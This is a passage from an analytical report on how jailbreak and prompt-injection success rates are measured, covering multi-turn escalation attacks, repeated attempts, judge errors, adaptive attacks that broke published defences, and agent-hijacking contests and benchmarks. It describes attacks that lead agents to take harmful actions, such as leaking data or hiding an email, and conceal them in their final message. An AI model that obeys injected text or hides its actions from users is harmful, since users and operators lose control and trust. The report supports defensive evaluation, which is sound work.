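Before the controls, the attacks' success rates ranged from 24% to 81%. Afterwards they ranged from 8% to 25%, and Crescendo moved from last place to second. For three of the attacks, much of the published success came from the amount of searching. For Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, lenient judging mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues also compared working through a pool of prepared strategies with repeating one fixed strategy and relying on random variation. After enough runs, the two did about equally well, so some of the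 success that people might have credited to planning was due to chance.

That doesn't prove the sceptic right, because all five attacks use several turns and the study had no single-message attack to compare them with. It shows how much repetition contributes to the published rates, but not how well the attacks would do without a conversation. The results also hint that feedback helps, since the two attacks that did best on GPT-5 under the strictest conditions write each message after reading the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance.

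Li, Wulianghai and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They took the same harmful requests and either asked once, asked again with slight rewording after each refusal, or worked up to the request gradually using the Foot-in-the-Door method. The conversations with repeated requests were about as long as the gradual ones.

| Target model | Ask once | Ask again | Escalate gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
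| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating a request added between two and six percentage points, and escalation added far more. This isn't settled, for two reasons. First, a model that continues patterns may well keep refusing after a string of refusals, so repeating a request in one conversation isn't the same as sending it in ten fresh ones. Second, Foot-in-the-Door's score depended on the judge more than any other attack's in *MT-JailBench*. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 87% by its own judge and 18% when all three judges had to agree. A lenient judge could favour escalation in particular, because a gradual conversation produces plenty of related but harmless text.

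In another experiment, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of turns constant and varied only the sensitivity and order of the earlier questions. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 82% of the time when the questions grew steadily more sensitive, compared with 46% when they stayed mild and 48% when their order was shuffled. On some weaker models, steadily rising sensitivity only tied with one of the alternatives. Context therefore seems to have an effect separate from the number of turns, at least on some models.

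In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of that context an attack needs. They took successful attacks of up to five turns, deleted the attacker's earliest messages, and sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. They define an attack's effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that still reaches the original score. On average, it was about half the attack. For more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough.

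Wei and colleagues point out that the deleted messages may still have been useful, because the attacker might not have thought of the later ones without seeing the model's replies. If they are right, much of what looks like the effect of built-up context comes from feedback, and earlier turns help attackers find effective messages more than they help those messages work. The estimate of one half is probably a little low. The model gives new, partly random replies to each shortened version, and the measure uses the shortest version that succeeds, so a lucky replay can make an attack seem to need fewer messages than it does.

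### Two models over four turns

Most of these experiments average over models or study one at a time. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) followed two models turn by turn, and their results moved in opposite directions. The researchers took 466 questions patients might ask a medical chatbot, covering harmful advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination, and extended each into a four-turn conversation in which the user keeps pressing. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as unsafe.

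The follow-ups came in three versions. The simplest was a fixed script that used urgency, then a false claim of authority, then emotional pressure. In the second, an attacker model kept that order but reworded each message after reading the reply. In the third, live version, the attacker model, GPT-4o-mini, chose its own approach at every turn.

| Model under attack | Follow-up messages | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
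|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed script | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded script | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live attacker | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live attacker | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies at statistically indistinguishable rates on the first turn. By the fourth turn, with both models facing the same live attacker, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that stopped after one message would have missed this difference. Both models now have successors, but a single-turn test could miss the same kind of difference between other models.

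The figures are also relevant to the dispute about repetition, because they are rates at each turn and not running totals. If every turn were just another independent try at the same request, the rate would stay near a third. It more than doubled for one model and fell almost to zero for the other, so something in the conversation was changing the odds. The follow-ups differed from the opening questions, which may explain part of the change.

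The live attacker finished 19 percentage points ahead of the reworded script. Sheoran and Hao attribute this lead to the attacker's freedom to choose a tactic, which would be an advantage of feedback. But 51% of its first follow-ups restated the request with no particular strategy, and GPT-4.1-mini often gave unsafe replies to those too, so the model may simply have been vulnerable to repeated requests. Unsafe replies about health misinformation rose from 15% to 84%, while the rate for misdiagnosis started at 70% and had less room to rise. Most unsafe replies were partial lapses, and on the fourth turn only 38 of the 466 conversations produced a full violation.

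Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have treated persistence as a warning sign. It pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies. With a model like this, a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances but also gives the defender more evidence. An operator can preserve that evidence by keeping refused messages in the conversation, even if users can edit them in the chat window.

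When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both attacker and target, the target's unsafe rate on the second turn was 49%, compared with 28% when GPT-4o-mini attacked. They couldn't take this comparison further because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write attacks. It refused in 54% of conversations by the fourth turn, and the software passed those refusals to the target as if a user had sent them. The 19-fold gap was therefore measured with two models facing one fairly weak attacker. Neither model had an operator's standing instructions, which might have made both safer. The judge was the same model as the live attacker and saw only the latest message and reply, so it may have misjudged replies whose meaning depended on earlier turns.

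Sheoran and Hao also tried a safeguard outside the model. A classifier screened the conversation and, when it flagged a request as harmful, added a note to the user's message naming the type of risk and the expected behaviour. By the fourth turn, it put fewer than half of the messages in the correct category, but most errors were between kinds of harm, and it rarely labelled a harmful message harmless. The notes still cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe replies on that turn from 79% to 27%. However, the classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless test questions, while a version built on Claude Sonnet flagged 16.

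## How attack success is measured, and what repetition does to it

Testers can measure attack success per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. A scenario is one goal in one setting, such as getting the shop's assistant to pay a late refund, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. More attempts raise the per-scenario rate, so careful testers state how many they allowed, k, and report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of the k succeeds.

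The same attacks can produce very different success rates, depending on how success is counted. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded just over 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. Dividing successes by user sessions instead gave an average of 12.7%. Measured by target behaviour, the rate was 100%, because participants repeatedly got every model to do every forbidden thing on the list. All three figures are correct, but the per-attempt rate is of little use to an operator facing determined attackers.

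### From one attempt to many

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that no attempt affects another. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which leaves

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Repeating an attack raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, even if the attack itself doesn't improve. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time.

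In practice, repeating an attack usually raises its success rate less than the formula predicts. One example is Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025 that the company has since replaced. According to its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark by collecting attacks from its competition platform and keeping those that worked on several models. It then measured success within one, ten and a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results, shown below beside two calculations.

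| Attempts allowed | Measured | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance | If 63% of scenarios had a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at a hundred, because it treats all scenarios as equally hard. If some are easy and others are almost impossible, attacks succeed early on the easy ones, and most further attempts on the rest fail. The last column shows results calculated for a hypothetical mixture of two kinds of scenario, which match the measured curve almost exactly.

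That doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. If each attempt on them had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, they would add less than half a percentage point to the success rate at 100 attempts, too little to notice, but about 23 points at 10,000 attempts. A curve that seems to level off at 100 attempts may therefore rise again with more.

Other tests show directly that scenarios differ in difficulty. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) pitted an automated attacker against a small open model 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker won more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never won. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5, reported in the Opus 4.6 system card, shows the same clustering. When the model reasoned in writing before acting, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario succeeded in 6.4% of attempts.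 By the formula, at least one attempt would succeed in 48% of scenarios, but that happened in only 19%. In those scenarios, roughly a third of the attempts worked.

Attempts on the same scenario can also be correlated. If the shop's assistant tends to refuse anyone who claims to be a manager, twenty different manager stories are little more likely to succeed than one. Gray Swan's fixed collection probably contains many near-repeats like these, since its competitors often reused one template for several goals. Correlation can also help attackers. If an attacker learns from each refusal, the tenth attempt is better than the first, and the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. The three numbers for Opus 4.5 aren't enough to determine how much of the shortfall comes from unequal scenarios and how much from repetitive attacks.

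Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn unequal difficulty into a forecasting method. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, it follows that

P(success within N attempts) ≈ 1 − C·N^(−α),

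where C is a constant and a small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts still leaves about 40% of the surviving requests unbroken. With equal chances, hardly any would survive. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler baseline missed by twelve. It still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, so it fits automated retries better than a person who learns.

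The ranking of attacks by success rate can reverse as attempts accumulate. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini trailed another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The attack that started behind presumably had some chance on a wider range of requests, while the other did very well on fewer of them. A company that chose its defences from single-attempt results could prepare for the wrong attack.

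Attack success rose more steeply with repeated attempts against Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in a harder setting. Anthropic had the model operate a computer through its graphical interface, while Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, planted injections and refined them after each failure. With written reasoning switched on and no outside safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker reached 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have passed 78.6% after eight tries. All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of 1/14, so it probably had only 14 goals, of which the attacker reached 11.

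The small number of goals makes models harder to compare. In the same setting, 28.0% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 looks clearly better, but within 200 attempts, attacks had achieved 78.6% of the goals against both models. With only 14 goals, chance could easily have hidden or reversed a real difference of one goal. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because Shade had been optimised against Claude models and the test made its injections easy for the model to encounter.

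Attack success rates are much lower for later models, but repeated attempts still raise them. In July 2026, Schneier on Security reported that Opus 5's rates on another indirect-injection test were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The formula gives about 3% for 15 attempts.

The shop can't tell from any of these averages how likely its own assistant is to fail. Under the two-group mixture in the table, an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed if the refund rule resembled the easy scenarios and would never succeed if it resembled the hard ones. Attackers can also choose their goals rather than pick them at random, so if refunds are well protected but customer addresses are not, they can go after the addresses.

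### What zero successes can show

Shade had no successes against Opus 4.6 in coding environments, even with 200 attempts per goal. A zero is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number and quality of the attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without using a jailbreak. On the first try, neither a keyword check nor an AI judge found any successes. The researchers then sent each unchanged request 100 times, and the AI judge found at least one successful reply for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the true share may be lower, but the initial zero didn't mean that the model would always refuse.

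The rule of three estimates how high an attack's success rate could be when no attempt has yet succeeded. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest plausible chance of success per attempt, p, at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. For Llama 2's first 50 refusals, the upper bound is about 6% per attempt, which is easily consistent with what happened over the next hundred.

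A public challenge called hackmyclaw gives a much tighter bound. Fernando Irarrázaval, a software developer, connected an assistant running Opus 4.6 to an email address, gave it a file of secrets, and invited strangers to make it reveal them. The assistant's only special protection was a short set of instructions not to disclose the file or obey commands in emails. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody got the secret. By the rule of three, the success rate was probably below 3/6,000, or 0.05% per attempt.

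Even if those attempts were independent, the bound would not rule out success by a persistent attacker. At a true rate of 0.05%, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts were not fully independent, since one participant sent 20 variations within four minutes. Counting each person as a single trial is more cautious and gives a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15% per person.

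The bound applies to the people who took part and the conditions they faced. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, reports that most attacks were one-shot attempts. The assistant did not answer every email, so attackers often couldn't get feedback or build up a conversation, both of which help make multi-turn attacks effective. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, but hackmyclaw barely tested the first kind of attacker.

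The number of attacks may also have helped the assistant. After a few hundred emails it began skipping messages that looked like injections, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. In an ordinary inbox, one malicious email arrives among hundreds of real ones without that warning. The task was also unusually clear-cut, because an assistant can protect a secrets file by never discussing it, while the shop's assistant has to pay some refunds and refuse others.

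Willison took the result as a sign that the companies' training against injections is working, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Both conclusions seem right. Opus 4.6 held out against 6,000 emails in hackmyclaw, but 17.8% of Shade's single attempts on a graphical interface succeeded, at least 350 times the upper bound from hackmyclaw. The attackers, the task and the interface all differed, so an attack success rate for Opus 4.6 is meaningful only if the attacker and the task are specified.

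### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive test revises its attacks based on the target's responses. Static tests are easy to run and repeat. However, developers often train or tune a defence on the same published attacks, or on close relatives. A good score may then show only that the defence blocks old wording, and it is little evidence of how the defence would handle an attacker who reads a refusal and tries something else.

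In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how large the difference can be. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tailored automated attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the highest rate the paper's main text reports for the automated attacks.

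| How the defence works | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate filter to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
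| | Data Sentinel | above 80% |

Nasr and colleagues report results for three of these defences when tested against fixed attacks from the same benchmark. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. MELON depends partly on secrecy. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked, so secrecy helped, but not much.

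Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people succeeded in all of them. But the human score counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, so it doesn't measure how likely any one customer would be to do so.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues themselves warn. Each defence had its own benchmark and definition of success, and Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model performed a task that the attacker had substituted for the user's, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also placed no tight limit on computing power and sometimes let the attacker see a filter's confidence score, which a customer at the shop could not see. That is a fair way to test whether a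 defence can be broken, but it shows little about the resources needed to break it. They also concede that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks.

The results refute the original claims of near-total protection, and they changed how developers test. Both Anthropic system cards cite the paper when they warn against relying on static benchmarks. The Opus 4.5 curve above is a static result because Gray Swan froze the set of attacks before running the test, although people had developed those attacks by adapting to live models. The graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 was adaptive.

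Adaptive attackers vary widely in skill. Anthropic first ran the graphical-interface test with an older version of the Shade attacker, which reached only 7% of its goals within 200 attempts when Opus 4.6 acted without written reasoning. A stronger version reached 86%. An adaptive test can therefore produce a success rate near zero because the attacker is weak. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

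### Why published rates rarely compare

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must represent quantities that can meaningfully be compared, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. No medical journal would accept that comparison, but jailbreak studies quite often make similar ones.

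The measured success rate can depend more on the choice of judge than on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three small open models. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the requests as successes. An AI judge that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. When the team read 50 of the final replies from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

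Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because its mistakes can favour one model. If a model's true success rate is s, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = h·s + f·(1 − s),

where h is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

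A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate more when each scenario is attempted many times. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, then a test with 50 attempts per scenario will show a successful attack in about 40% of scenarios, even if every reply was harmless. A judge that is good enough for single attempts may therefore be useless for measuring whether any of a hundred attempts succeeds. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled.

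The number of attempts behind each rate is often just as uneven. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study in which one jailbreak outperformed another by 89% to 31%. The higher rate counted the best of 392 replies per request, while the lower rate was based on one reply per request. If a request has even a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries will nearly always include a success. In their own experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best elaborate jailbreak in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Anyone proposing a new attack should at least show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

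In a conversation, testers must also decide what counts as one attempt. If a customer argues with the shop's assistant for ten messages and gets the refund on the last, one tester may record a single success and another nine failures and a success. The news site VentureBeat cited Promptfoo tests in which jailbreak success against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, rose from a 4.3% baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios, and presented this as evidence of how defences weaken under sustained attack. It may be, but going from a baseline to a multi-turn attack changes the wording and strategy as well as the number of messages.

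The per-attempt success rate depends on when the tester stops. Suppose every attack works in one scenario and none works in another, with up to ten attempts allowed on each. A tester who makes all 20 attempts records 10 successes, a rate of 50%. A tester who moves on after the first success records one success in 11 attempts, or 9%. The model and the per-scenario rate of 50% are the same in both cases, but stopping early removes most of the easy successes from the count. Stopping at the first reported success also means that if the judge was wrong, the error stays in the results, because nobody tries that scenario again.

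Finally, some rates describe a model alone and others describe it with outside safeguards. On the graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the browser test, where the attacker had ten attempts, they reduced the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 without written reasoning from 16.2% to 1.5%. The rate with safeguards applies to a customer who buys the whole product, while the rate without them is more accurate for an operator who rents only the model and builds a separate agent around it.

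Developers do not publish enough to correct for all this. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had broken down its injection results for Opus 4.6 by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, while OpenAI had published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google had described Gemini 3 only as better than its predecessors. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that organisations also assume different attackers and use different judges. They recommend fixing the number of attempts before testing starts, so that a developer cannot pick whichever number makes its model look best.

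Results under the same benchmark name can differ. The 63% for Opus 4.5 seems to cover direct attacks and jailbreaks as well as indirect injections. When Anthropic published the ART results for Opus 4.6 a few months later, it included only indirect attacks and used corrected grading. In those results, Opus 4.5's attack success rate within a hundred attempts was 16.5%.

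## How well frontier models resist prompt injection

The newest public comparison of leading models is *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by the security vendor PromptArmor. It hides injections in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and PromptArmor modelled the injections on attacks its researchers had found in the real world. An attack succeeds if the agent does serious damage, for example by leaking data or running ransomware. Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. The table shows some of the results, which PromptArmor gives for k = 5.

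| Model | Developer | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | 10.1% to 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | 26.6% to 40.0% |
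| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | 87.4% to 95.4% |

Every rate on the full leaderboard is a multiple of 1/210, so PromptArmor probably counted 210 outcomes per model. If so, attacks succeeded five times against Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 times against Claude Fable 5.2. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap so much that the two could easily swap places in another run.

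PromptArmor, a security vendor with an incentive to show that its attacks work, advertises leading success rates against every provider's frontier models. It also says FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark on which any attack has beaten Carbon. The claim promotes the benchmark, but it also suggests that Carbon is hard to attack.

Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7, but Moonshot's rose from 31.4% with Kimi K3 to 50.0% with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, only tied with Opus 5, which came out in July, although *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The leaderboard omits Fable 5.1, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 improved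 on its direct predecessor.

### A competition to hijack agents unnoticed

PromptArmor generated its attacks with software. The best evidence of what people can do comes from a three-week public contest that Gray Swan held with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Researchers from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes wrote the paper.

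The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for work such as online shopping, finance or health care, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario started partway through an ordinary job, when the agent was about to read outside text such as an email, a product review or a comment in a file. The participant controlled part of that text. The harmful action was always related to the job. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant tries to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

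The participants had to make the agent do the harmful thing and keep its final message from revealing this. Dziemian and colleagues added the second requirement because users mostly see only the final message. Many agents keep a log of their actions, but it is usually too long and complicated for anyone to check properly. If a customer asks the shop's assistant to compare two kettles and it also sends her address to a seller, she won't find out unless the reply mentions it.

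Most scenarios used two checks to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge then scored the final message from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including concealment. The attack passed the judge's check only if every score was above 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the judge.

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The rates for the other models were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. These rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers excluded the four from a preliminary round. Even Opus 4.5 looks much weaker when the results are counted by scenario, since participants attacked it successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5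 Pro in all of them.

The headline rates are also lower than the rates at which agents did harm, because an attack counts as successful only if the agent conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message passed the judge in roughly half of those. For Opus 4.5, the final message passed in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. In the other three-quarters of those cases, the message failed, often presumably because it revealed something. That is useful if someone reads the message in time to undo the damage, but it doesn't help the shop if the agent has already paid a refund to a thief.

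Attempts to hijack agents succeeded most often when the agents were using tools (4.8%), followed by operating a computer (3.1%) and writing code (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. Some models didn't follow this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were hijacked more often when operating a computer (16.2% and 1.1%) than when using tools (8.9% and 0.6%). An operator who chooses a model by its overall rate could therefore pick the wrong one for a particular task.

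### How far the competition rates carry over

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, but that seems too strong. The participants did have advantages over a stranger who plants text in a product review, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the rates also depend on who took part, and better attackers could have done better with the same information. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results, and successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

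The organisers also switched off written reasoning for most of the models, to be fair to those that lack it. That might have made some models easier to attack than they are in normal use. In a later experiment, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it, so the effect was modest, at least for that model. The agent had only one turn, so the contest did not test attackers who can read the agent's reply and try again in the same conversation.

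A low average rate is also a poor guide to the danger of a single attack. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore mainly measures how hard it is to find an attack that works. Once someone has found one, it may work half the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its September model, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim. The average rate would predict the damage fairly well if a thousand senders each wrote a new, untested injection, but it would be far too low if every email carried the one injection that works.

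Dziemian and colleagues also found 63 nearly identical injections, all written by one participant, that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the models. They conclude that the models share a weakness, which probably comes from how developers train them to follow instructions, and they call for controls outside the model as well as better training.

### From a competition to a benchmark

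Gray Swan built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks, taking up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and tried them all on every model. Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, while 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. The success rate against Google's models fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest.

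A model's score on such a benchmark depends heavily on which models the attacks originally succeeded against. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Because people had found far more attacks that beat weak models, the set consists mostly of attacks that strong models can already resist. Adding more attacks that had beaten strong models would raise every model's attack success rate, even if the models themselves hadn't changed.

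Gray Swan intends to keep holding competitions, with new scenarios and current models. A model can score worse on a later version of the benchmark just because the attacks have improved, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same version. The next table uses the version from July 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5. Schneier on Security and The Decoder reported the results.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts, July 2026 |
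|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Every Claude model here did better than the best model from any other company, Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed almost the same as GPT-5.5. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the benchmark, which by then had 37 scenarios involving irreversible harm, such as stolen data or unintended payments.

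PromptArmor and Gray Swan both found Opus 5 harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, but their results differ on how much harder. Sol's rate was ten times that of Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark and only about three times on PromptArmor's. Opus 5 also did worse on PromptArmor's test at k = 5 than on Gray Swan's with 15 attempts. PromptArmor argues that established benchmarks rely on old attacks and simple tasks, and a long office task may well give an injection more chances to influence the agent. Another possibility is that Anthropic's training has prepared its models especially well for attacks like those in Gray Swan's competitions.

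There is some reason to suspect that developers trained their models on attacks that later appeared in the benchmark. After the contest, Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open ones so they could fix weaknesses. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also co-wrote the paper. The paper doesn't show that any developer trained on the benchmark's attacks. If one did, a good score would be weaker evidence that its model resists new attacks. A new competition, or a test by a company that didn't share its attacks in advance, is a better check than an old set of attacks.

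The score for Fable 5.1 also doesn't always measure that model alone. Anthropic puts classifiers around the Fable models to block risky requests, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model can answer it instead, which is called fallback. Anthropic left fallback on during its injection tests of Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute, because users will have it on too. The results therefore reflect what customers will use, but they combine the robustness of two models.

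Fallback should affect Fable 5.2 less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing, Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than with Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 still takes over for cybersecurity, and the newer Opus 5 for biology. The shop's refund assistant would rarely trigger either classifier, but an assistant that tests software for security holes might trigger them often, so its operator would also need to know how well Opus 4.8 resists injection.

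A model can also become better at resisting injected instructions without becoming more likely to refuse malicious requests from its own user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use without the usual safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other Anthropic evaluated. The injection results would reassure a shop worried about text hidden in a product listing, but the refusal rate matters more if the user is the attacker.

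### Browsers and graphical interfaces

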